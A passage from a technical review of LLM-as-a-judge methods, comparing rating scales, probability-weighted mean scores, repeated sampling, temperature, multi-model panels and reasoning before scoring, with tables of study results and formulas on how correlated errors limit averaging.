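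The large effect of scale comes mainly from one poor choice, rating toxicity from −3 to 3. Changing the scale moved the average toxicity rating by 0.19 points, but by only 0.07 when that scale is excluded. A harmless sentence should get −3, but 0 looks like the natural score for "not toxic", and the conversion turns a 0 into a 4 out of 7. A judge that made this mistake with one sentence in ten would raise the average by 0.3 points, about as much as the bias in the table. The same scale caused no special trouble for sentiment, where 0 means neutral. For toxicity, the long prompt, which says what each number means, removed most of the problem.

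Rounding explains the advantage of the finer scales more simply. The human score is an average, such as 4.6, but the examples in the short and long prompts showed whole numbers for every scale except 0 to 1. On a 1-to-7 scale, a judge that has to choose between 4 and 5 will miss 4.6 even if its judgment is perfect. On a 0-to-100 scale, whole numbers are only 0.06 points apart after conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, so rounding barely changes the score.

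It is possible to estimate how much error rounding should add. Rounding to whole numbers adds about 1/12 to the variance of the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$\text{error after rounding}\approx 0.8\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{12}}$$

For sentiment, the error of about 0.33 on the finer scales implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.41. Rounding should raise the error to 0.40, and the actual error on the 1-to-7 scale was 0.41. For toxicity, the same calculation raises the error from 0.55 to 0.60, and the actual error was 0.61. Rounding alone could therefore explain nearly all of the difference. A judge that could give a score like 4.6 on a 1-to-7 scale would probably do about as well as one that scores from 0 to 100.

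### The case for a scale from 0 to 5

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a different conclusion. They compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, all with fractions allowed, on 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students scored the items on every scale, in sessions about a week or more apart. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same items without extended reasoning.

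They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is lower when one side is harsher than the other, unlike Pearson correlation. Li and colleagues treat the average human score and the average model score as two raters. For $n$ items, the formula is then

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{I-E}{I+E+\frac{2}{n}(R-E)}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the items differ from one another, $R$ how much the two raters' average scores differ, and $E$ the remaining disagreement. In the earlier example, the judge scored four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and people scored them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation was 1, but $I$ is 3.33, $R$ is 2 and $E$ is 0, so the ICC is only 0.77.

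The table gives the ICC between people and models on each scale.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
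| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over 0 to 100 is only 0.013. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around its score of 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for both other scales. Each benchmark contributes only 25 items, so the differences between scales on a single benchmark are even less certain. Three models agreed best with people on 0 to 5 and two on 0 to 100, while Llama 3.3 70B did equally well on both.

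Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. The 0-to-5 scale came first in five of the eight cases, the 0-to-100 scale came first in two, and they tied for first in one. This is weak evidence that the 0-to-5 scale has a small advantage.

The range of the scale doesn't easily explain the poor result for 0 to 10, since both a narrower and a wider scale did better. The human raters probably account for some of it. The six men's agreement with one another fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six women agreed with one another almost equally well on both scales, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. In groups this small, one or two erratic raters could produce such a gap.

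### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. They have only one scale in common, 0 to 100, and it ranked near the top in both.

| | Li and colleagues | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 6 models without extended reasoning | 10 reasoning models |
| Material | 150 items from six benchmarks | 1,022 short sentences |
| Scales | 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 100 | 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 |
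| Fractions | allowed on every scale | shown in examples only for 0 to 1 |
| Human ratings | 12 people, on every scale | 10 or 15 people per sentence, on 1 to 7 only |
| Measure | intraclass correlation | bias and mean absolute error |
| Best result | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 |

Li and colleagues' judges could give scores such as 3.5 on the 0-to-5 scale, so they lost little precision by using a short scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges mostly had to round on their short scales, which made them less accurate. If this explanation is right, the results are compatible, and the number of distinct scores a judge can give matters more than the scale's maximum. Giving the same judges a 1-to-7 scale with and without decimals would test this directly.

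The studies also differ in whether people rated on every scale or only one. In Li and colleagues' study, people used every scale, so changing the scale could alter the human scores as well as the judge's. If people use only one scale, changing the judge's scale affects only the judge's scores. That design is closer to the situation of a developer who already has human ratings and is choosing a prompt.

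Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, especially for open-ended text. Li and colleagues had each model score the same items on all three scales and converted the results to a common range. The ICC between a model's own scores averaged 0.95 on ToxiGen but 0.74 on MT-Bench, and fell to 0.48 for Mistral-7B, the smallest judge. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores would probably have varied somewhat even if they had used the same scale three times.

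The scale can also change which judge looks best. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment task, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100. The judges were so close on this task that small shifts could reorder them, which is one reason to combine several models rather than pick the single best one. A developer comparing judges should therefore use the scale and prompt planned for the real evaluation. For most tasks, a sensible starting point is the human raters' scale, with decimals allowed and at least the two ends described.

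## Does averaging over several scores or several judges help?

The mean of a judge's score distribution, which G-Eval uses, agrees with human ratings better than the most probable score does, mostly because it breaks ties. It needs no extra model calls. Asking the same judge several times helps a little, and combining different models can cancel some of their individual biases. Adding more answers or models soon brings little further benefit, because they share many of the same mistakes.

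### The mean against the most probable score

Suppose a judge scores two answers to the question about the blood pressure drug, and the table gives the probability of each score.

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most probable score | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, so they tie. The first answer has the higher mean score, because the judge's second most likely score was 5 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

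Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of reading a score, using 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human votes agreed. Judges scored answers from 1 to 9 and earned one point for scoring the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. The table gives the percentage of points earned when the judge scored each answer separately and without reasoning first.

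| Judge | RewardBench, most probable score | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most probable score | MT-Bench, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

The three small judges gained at least about twice as much as GPT-4o. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried prompts with reasoning and prompts that show both answers at once. With the four parts of RewardBench counted separately, the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. Many of these cases share the same judges and answers, so the count is weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments would be.

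Nearly all of the gain in the table's RewardBench columns comes from ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean earned 72% of the points instead of the 50% that a tie earns. That is worth

$$0.17\times(0.72-0.50)\approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, 35% of pairs tied and the mean earned 69% on them, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. When the two most probable scores differ, the mean hardly changes the result.

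A finer scale doesn't remove the ties by itself. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had the judges score from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable scores still tied on 20% of pairs and Llama's on 24%, apparently because the judges often give the same few scores. Using the mean on that scale, rounded to a whole number, reduced ties to 3% and 7%. On the 9-point scale, rounding the mean removed most of its advantage, leaving GPT-4o at 85.2% and Llama at 75.0%.

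The mean is therefore most useful for ranking answers or comparing models. It needs more care when a developer wants a pass or fail. With a pass mark of 4, both answers about the drug pass on their most probable score, but the second fails on its mean of 3.75. Switching to the mean makes this test stricter even though the judge hasn't changed, so the developer has to set the pass mark again using human labels.

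Some ways of reading the distribution also penalize doubt. The "risk-averse mean" subtracts a measure of how far the score might fall below the average:

$$\mu-\sqrt{\sum_s p(s)\,\max(\mu-s,\,0)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$. An answer that is certain to get a 4 still scores 4, but one with equal chances of a 3 and a 5 drops to 3.3, even though its mean is also 4. This adjustment raised GPT-4o's result on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. On MT-Bench it raised GPT-4o's result by 0.2 points and lowered Llama's by 0.1, so the plain mean is good enough for most purposes.

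None of these methods helps if the judge puts nearly all its probability on one score. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.99 to a score of 4, its mean score will be close to 4 whatever people think of the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* that language models are often overconfident in this way, partly because training usually rewards a single correct output. Having the judge reason before it gives a score can also narrow the distribution.

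Their remedy is to fine-tune the judge on the full spread of human ratings. If three of five people gave an answer a 4 and two gave it a 5, the training target is 0.6 and 0.4 rather than a plain 4. The loss for each item combines two terms:

$$\alpha\sum_s h(s)\log\frac{h(s)}{q(s)}\;-\;(1-\alpha)\log q(s^*)$$

The first term measures how far the judge's probabilities $q$ are from the human shares $h$. The second rewards the judge for predicting the most common human score $s^*$, which keeps training stable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Since five people give only a rough estimate of what a larger group would say, Chen, Zhang and colleagues also shift the human shares slightly during training, in whichever direction increases the judge's loss most. They report that judges trained this way match the spread of human opinion better than judges trained on the most common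 label alone. The method needs several ratings per item, which few developers have.

### Asking the same judge several times

If a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, a developer can estimate the mean score from repeated samples. Yamauchi and colleagues sampled five scores per answer on BIGGEN-Bench and combined them in three ways. The table gives each method's correlation with human scores under the full rubric prompt.

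| Judge | Greedy decoding | Majority of five | Median of five | Mean of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The mean won in all 12 combinations of judge and prompt that Yamauchi and colleagues tried. It can take a value such as 4.4, while the majority and the median return a whole number and don't show that the judge's scores were split between 4 and 5. They conclude that sampling consistently beats greedy decoding, but when Llama had no criteria, the majority and the median did slightly worse than greedy decoding. The mean still did better, at 0.555 against 0.524 for greedy decoding.

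Five samples may already give most of the available benefit. If single scores correlate with people at $r_1$ and repeated scores for the same answers correlate with one another at $c$, the average of $m$ scores should correlate with people at

$$r_m=\frac{r_1}{\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{m}}}$$

Averaging removes the part of the judge's scores that varies between runs and leaves the part that stays the same, whether or not people agree with it. Yamauchi and colleagues don't report $c$, but Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores is a reasonable stand-in, at 0.908 for GPT-4o and 0.806 for Llama. Using the greedy result for $r_1$, the formula predicts 0.660 for GPT-4o and 0.645 for Llama, close to the measured 0.666 and 0.641. With unlimited samples, it predicts only 0.666 and 0.661.

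These predictions are rough because a greedy score is not quite the same as a single random sample, but they still explain why GPT-4o gained less than Llama. GPT-4o's scores varied less between runs, so averaging had less noise to remove.

### Temperature is a separate setting

Greedy decoding and the mean of five samples differ in both temperature, which controls how random each score is, and the number of scores averaged. A single score sampled at a high temperature is random but not averaged.

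In tests that change only the temperature, the effects are small. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran two of their judges at four temperatures. The table gives each judge's intraclass correlation with the average human score on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Judge | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.782 |

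Agreement was slightly lower at the two higher temperatures, as expected if they add noise to each score. Results on the other scales were more erratic. The largest swing was Gemini's on the 0-to-100 scale, where agreement fell to 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and rose back to 0.784 at 1.0. A real effect of temperature would probably not reverse like that, so the swing looks like chance.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, found an even smaller effect. Their judges checked whether an AI agent had chosen the right software tools and called them correctly and in the right order. Changing the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 or 1.0 moved one judge's agreement with the reference by at most 0.6 percentage points, and a second judge's by at most 0.25. The reference ratings came from a program, which matched a human annotator on 92.7% of the ratings in a sample of 120 cases.

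A developer who wants only one score per answer can therefore use a temperature of zero without losing anything. Averaging several scores requires a higher temperature, because otherwise the samples will be nearly identical.

### A stable verdict can still be wrong

Repetition makes verdicts more stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The comparisons covered 29 questions and were deliberately close, since both answers were usually good. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its most common verdict for that question.

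The average combines 14 questions on which the judges departed from their usual verdict only 2.9% of the time with 15 on which they did so 23.6% of the time. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these reversals probably reflect position bias rather than randomness. At a temperature of zero, reversals fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining reversals probably occurred because the provider's servers don't process every request in exactly the same way.

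Yagubyan also calculated how many votes a judge needs before the majority reliably matches its verdict over all 50 runs. Three votes matched it 90% of the time, and 11 matched it 95%. For the 15 unstable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

Scores for single answers were noisy too. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Averaging $n$ scores per answer gives the gap a 95% margin of error of about

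$$1.96\times0.6\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A gap of 0.36 points exceeds that margin only after about 22 scores per answer, and a gap of 0.19 only after about 77. The developer then knows which answer the judge prefers, but not whether people prefer the same one. The study has no human ratings of these answers.

Instability across repeated votes seems to be a smaller problem than disagreement between judges. Even after 50 votes each, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini reached the same verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. At most one judge can be right on each of the other seven, and more votes from either would not show which. Rewording the prompt also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Both judges come from OpenAI, so judges from different companies might disagree more.

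### Panels of different models

If each model has its own biases, averaging several models should cancel some of them. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised the idea. It combined several smaller models from different families into a panel whose members judged independently, without the debate that ChatEval uses. Over six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards any one model family, and cost less than a seventh as much. Single judges at the time were models such as GPT-4, so the saving may not hold at current prices.

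More recent evidence is mixed. In their comparison of scales, Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested the average of six models against single models. The table gives intraclass correlations with the average human score.

| Judge | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six models | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4o, the best single model | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B, the weakest single model | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

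The average beat the best model on every scale, even though Mistral 7B had the same weight as GPT-4o. Part of the gain probably comes from harsh and generous models cancelling each other out, which raises the intraclass correlation.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured this cancellation directly by comparing the bias of single judges with that of groups of three.

| What differs within the group | Reduction, sentiment | Reduction, toxicity |
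| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, with prompt and scale free to differ | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Combining prompts or scales while keeping the same model helped less. Varying the scale gave a 25.2% reduction for toxicity, but only 4.6% without the problematic −3 to 3 scale.

If the judges' biases were independent and equally likely to be high or low, averaging three judges would divide the typical bias by $\sqrt3$, a 42% reduction. The first row of the table comes close to that, since a mixed group is likely to include models that rate too high and others that rate too low.

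The improvement is small in absolute terms. On the 7-point scale, a typical bias would fall from 0.07 points to about 0.04 for sentiment, and from 0.16 to about 0.10 for toxicity. The result concerns averages over hundreds of sentences, where scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, so it doesn't show that the group rated individual sentences 35% more accurately. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge, and going beyond three added little.

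Verma and colleagues found no benefit from a panel of six judges. On the hardest tasks, when the prompt did not include the correct sequence of tool calls, the panel agreed with the reference program 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.4, the best single judge. The judges tended to fail on the same cases, so the other judges could rarely correct one that was wrong.

### Why shared errors limit the benefit

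Let each judge's error on an item be its score minus the score people would give. Suppose the errors average out to zero over many items and have variance $v$, and that the errors of any two judges correlate at $\rho$. The average of $m$ judges then has an error variance of

$$V_m=v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If $\rho$ is 0, four judges cut the variance to a quarter of the original. If $\rho$ is 0.5, four judges cut it to 0.625 of the original, and no number of judges can cut it below half. The panel is equivalent to $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent judges, which cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

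*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) estimates such a number for a panel of 32 models. The models labeled items from ChaosNLI, a dataset of questions about what can be inferred from short texts, where people often disagree on the answer. When a single label counted as correct for each item, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes, depending on the task. In the formula above, that corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.43 to 0.49.

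Where people disagree, one correct label may be the wrong target. Li, Yu and Li therefore also asked how well the panel reproduced the full split of human opinion. Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. The label of one randomly chosen person differs from that split by an expected squared distance of

$$1-(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2)=0.54$$

The combined labels of $n$ random people would be off by $0.54/n$, so a panel whose split is off by 0.18 is as accurate as three people. By this measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

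Errors overlap even more between repeated votes from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled several verdicts from the same judge on each pair of answers and took the majority. On LLMBar, the correlation between samples' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

To predict how accurate such a jury will be, Yang and colleagues give every item its own probability $q$ that the judge gets it right. Across items, $q$ follows a beta distribution:

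$$q\sim\text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big)\qquad s=\frac1\rho-1$$

Here $p$ is the judge's overall accuracy. A jury of three is right when at least two votes are right, so its expected accuracy is the average of $3q^2-2q^3$ over all items. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of three votes |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
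| 0.95 | 70.0% |

At a high correlation, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for most items, which means the judge nearly always gets the item wrong or nearly always gets it right. Voting doesn't change that. It matters only for the items in between, and it can make the judge less accurate on some of them. If the judge is right about an item 60% of the time, 11 votes raise that to 75%, but if it is right 40% of the time, they lower it to 25%.

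The formula's predictions for the observed juries had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for a formula that treated the votes as independent. For Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, one, three and five votes gave accuracies of 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482. The gain from one vote to five is about 8 of the 419 pairs and may well be chance, since voting should, if anything, make a judge that is right less than half the time slightly worse. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

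Yang and colleagues saw much larger changes when two judges debated for up to three rounds. With Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 0.243 from the first round to the final verdict, reaching 0.897. But GLM-5.1 scored 0.900 on its own. The debate probably just moved the weaker judge towards the stronger one's verdict, in which case using GLM-5.1 alone would have been as accurate and much cheaper. When both judges were strong or came from the same family, the gain was between 0.005 and 0.050. The software also recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for the first answer, which may have understated the starting accuracy.

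### Choosing judges that make different mistakes

A weak judge can drag down a panel. Suppose a second judge's typical error is $k$ times as large as the first's, and the two sets of errors correlate at $\rho$. Averaging the two beats the first judge alone only if

$$k<\sqrt{\rho^2+3}-\rho$$

If two judges' errors are independent, averaging in the second judge can help even when its errors are up to 1.7 times as large as the first's. That limit falls to 1.3 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.1 at 0.8. A panel therefore works best when its members are about equally good and make different mistakes. This may be why the six-model average did well in one study and added nothing in another.

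Li, Yu and Li tried every possible panel of five or seven judges on four datasets. The most accurate individual judges never made the best panel. Replacing at most two of them with more distinctive models raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its measured diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

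Diversity alone is a poor target, though. Li, Yu and Li constructed a case in which a more diverse panel was further from the human labels, even though its members were no less accurate. Judges can make different errors that don't cancel out. Developers need human labels to find out which combination works, and because gains of about one point are small, they should check them on items they didn't use to choose the panel.

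### What the extra calls buy

The table compares the main results by the number of calls needed per answer or pair. The measures differ between rows, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | Calls | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the score distribution, GPT-4o | 1 | most probable score | 84.0% to 88.0% on RewardBench |
| Mean of five samples, GPT-4o | 5 | greedy decoding | correlation from 0.635 to 0.666 |
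| Majority of five votes, Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | one vote | accuracy from 0.463 to 0.482 |
| Average of three models | 3 | one model | average bias 19% to 37% smaller |
| Average of six models, 0-to-5 scale | 6 | best single model | intraclass correlation from 0.816 to 0.853 |
| Panel of six models on hard tool-use tasks | 6 | best single model | 79.8% to 79.5% |

On the code tasks, neither G-Eval with its 20 samples nor BatchEval with its five shared calls clearly improved on a single prompt.

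A developer with access to token probabilities should start with the probability-weighted mean score, since it adds no calls. Without token probabilities, averaging about five samples gives most of the benefit of repetition. If the budget allows more calls, adding a second or third model of similar quality from another family usually helps more than taking further samples from the first, because it can correct mistakes that the first judge makes every time.

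For comparisons between two answers, it also helps to limit most of the extra runs to pairs on which the judge disagrees with itself. At the rates Yagubyan measured, two runs of the same judge would disagree on roughly a fifth of closely matched pairs. Running 1,000 such pairs 11 times each takes 11,000 calls. Running each pair twice and adding nine runs only where the first two disagree takes about 4,000. Pairs that remain split after 11 votes are good candidates for a human rater or a tie.

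## Does it help to let the judge reason before it scores?

Reasoning helps most when a small judge model chooses between two answers and there is something to check, such as a calculation. A strong judge with a good rubric agrees with people about equally well with or without reasoning. When a small judge scores answers one at a time, writing a short explanation first can make its scores less accurate.

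### Three meanings of "reasoning"

Some studies prompt the judge to explain its assessment before giving a score, which is the usual form of chain-of-thought. For the answer about the blood pressure drug, the judge might write that the answer is accurate but that patients may not know the word "hypertension", and then give it a 4. Other studies take models trained to think at length before answering and compare them with ordinary models, or with the same model when its thinking is switched off. A third group leaves thinking on and changes the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks.

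Testing one kind of reasoning provides little evidence about the others. A thinking model allowed to output only a score can still reason for several pages first, so removing the explanation from its output doesn't remove the reasoning.

A model writes from start to finish, so an explanation can inform the score only if it comes first. An explanation written after the score may still help a developer look for mistakes.

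In an early study, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated consistently better with human ratings when it was asked to explain them than when it could output only a number, as in G-Eval. The evaluation steps that G-Eval generates in advance did not always improve the correlation, perhaps because they contain nothing about the text being scored.

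### An explanation can stand in for missing criteria

Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o two versions of each prompt, one asking for feedback before the score and one asking for the score alone. The table gives correlations with human scores on BIGGEN-Bench.

| Prompt | One greedy score, direct | One greedy score, explained | Mean of five, direct | Mean of five, explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
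| Full prompt | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| No reference answer | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| No criteria | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Requiring an explanation made no real difference when the prompt was complete or lacked only the reference answer, but it did help when the criteria were missing. To explain its score, a judge must first decide what to look for, which the criteria would otherwise specify.

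Averaging several scores can provide some of the same benefit. When the judge had no criteria, the mean of five direct scores did about as well as a single score with an explanation (0.570 against 0.571), and five numbers take far fewer tokens than a paragraph of feedback.

A test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* supports the idea that judges lack a fixed standard unless given one. The paper's test suite, SAGE, has a judge compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and SAGE counts how often the two verdicts conflict. When judges first wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, these conflicts fell by 16%. This made the judges more consistent, but may not have made them agree more with people.

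### Why an explanation can make scores less informative

When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean of a judge's score distribution as the final score, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Many of these cases overlap, so the count overstates the evidence.

A likely cause is that explanations narrow the judge's score distribution. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench on a 9-point scale, the standard deviation of its scores averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one (0.103 and 0.039 as a share of the scale). The judge commits to one argument and gives the score that follows from it, so the mean contains less information about its uncertainty.

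Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write about the drug answer concentrate on its accuracy and lead to a mean score of 4.8. The other half concentrate on the medical term and lead to 3.6. Over all possible explanations the mean is 4.2, but greedy decoding follows only one of them, so the answer gets either 4.8 or 3.6. With $s$ for the score and $z$ for the explanation, the variance splits into two parts:

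$$\operatorname{Var}(s)=\mathbb E_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_z\big(\mathbb E[s\mid z]\big)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after a given explanation. The second is the disagreement between explanations, here $0.6^2=0.36$, which a single explanation doesn't reveal.

We can work out how much of the lost accuracy comes from narrowing. In the table, the total gain from removing explanations on RewardBench is the change in accuracy when using the most probable score plus the change in the mean's advantage over that score. All figures are in percentage points, for judges that scored each answer separately.

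| Judge | Accuracy of the mean, explained | Accuracy of the mean, direct | Total gain | From better most probable scores | From a larger advantage of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 8.9 |

For the three small judges, 60% to 85% of the gain comes from the mean. The rest comes from improvements in their most probable scores, so their short explanations also led them to some wrong conclusions. GPT-4o's explanations improved its most probable scores, which offset most of what it lost from narrowing.

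If this account is right, sampling several explanations and averaging the scores should restore the lost information. Yamauchi and colleagues drew five samples, each with its own explanation, and with the full prompt these did as well as direct scores. However, GPT-4o's scores had little lost information to restore, so repeating this with a small judge would be a better test.

### Choosing between two answers

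The same kind of explanation helped small judges when they had to pick the better of two answers. On RewardBench's maths and coding pairs, explaining first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between the answers, but lowered it from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored them separately. The judge and the answers were the same, so the difference must come from the format. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder than scoring them separately, and that small models need written reasoning to do it.

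Prometheus 2 shows the largest effect. On MT-Bench pairs where all the human votes agreed, its accuracy at choosing the better answer fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one, well below the 50% expected from random choices. Prometheus 2 was trained to write feedback before its verdict, and a prompt asking for the verdict alone was probably too different from that format. These figures use the mean of the judge's probabilities; with greedy decoding, accuracy fell only from 51.5% to 43.0%. When Prometheus 2 scored the same answers separately and without explanations, it reached 81.6%.

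SAGE also tests 13 judges on choosing between two answers. In its main experiment the judges explained each verdict, and in a follow-up they gave only the verdict. The table shows the share of pairs on which a judge's verdicts conflicted when the order of the answers was swapped, averaged over the judges. The answers in the easy pairs come from six models of very different strength, and those in the hard pairs come from a single model.

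| Pairs | With explanation | Verdict only | Judges that became less consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14.7% | 16.6% | 10 of 13 |
| Hard | 41.3% | 43.6% | 7 of 13 |

On the hard pairs, the effect of removing explanations varied widely between judges, which the averages don't show. Conflicts rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, but as a thinking model it could still reason before its verdict.

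The results on maths questions suggest that consistency shouldn't be treated as accuracy. Without explanations, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy maths pairs, but nine became more consistent on hard ones, possibly because the hard answers, all from one capable model, often reach the same result. A judge that doesn't check the working can call them equal in both orders and look perfectly consistent. Across the 13 judges, those with fewer conflicts made fewer errors on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but a change that makes a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

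### Judges that learned to think

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with and without thinking. The judges chose between two answers from RewardBench, shown in both orders. The table gives their accuracy in percent, including a version without thinking that used a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark.

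| Judge | Setting | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | no thinking | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B | no thinking, rubric | 71.0 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.6B | thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B | no thinking | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B | no thinking, rubric | 87.3 | 49.7 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 1.7B | thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
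| 4B | no thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B | no thinking, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| 4B | thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

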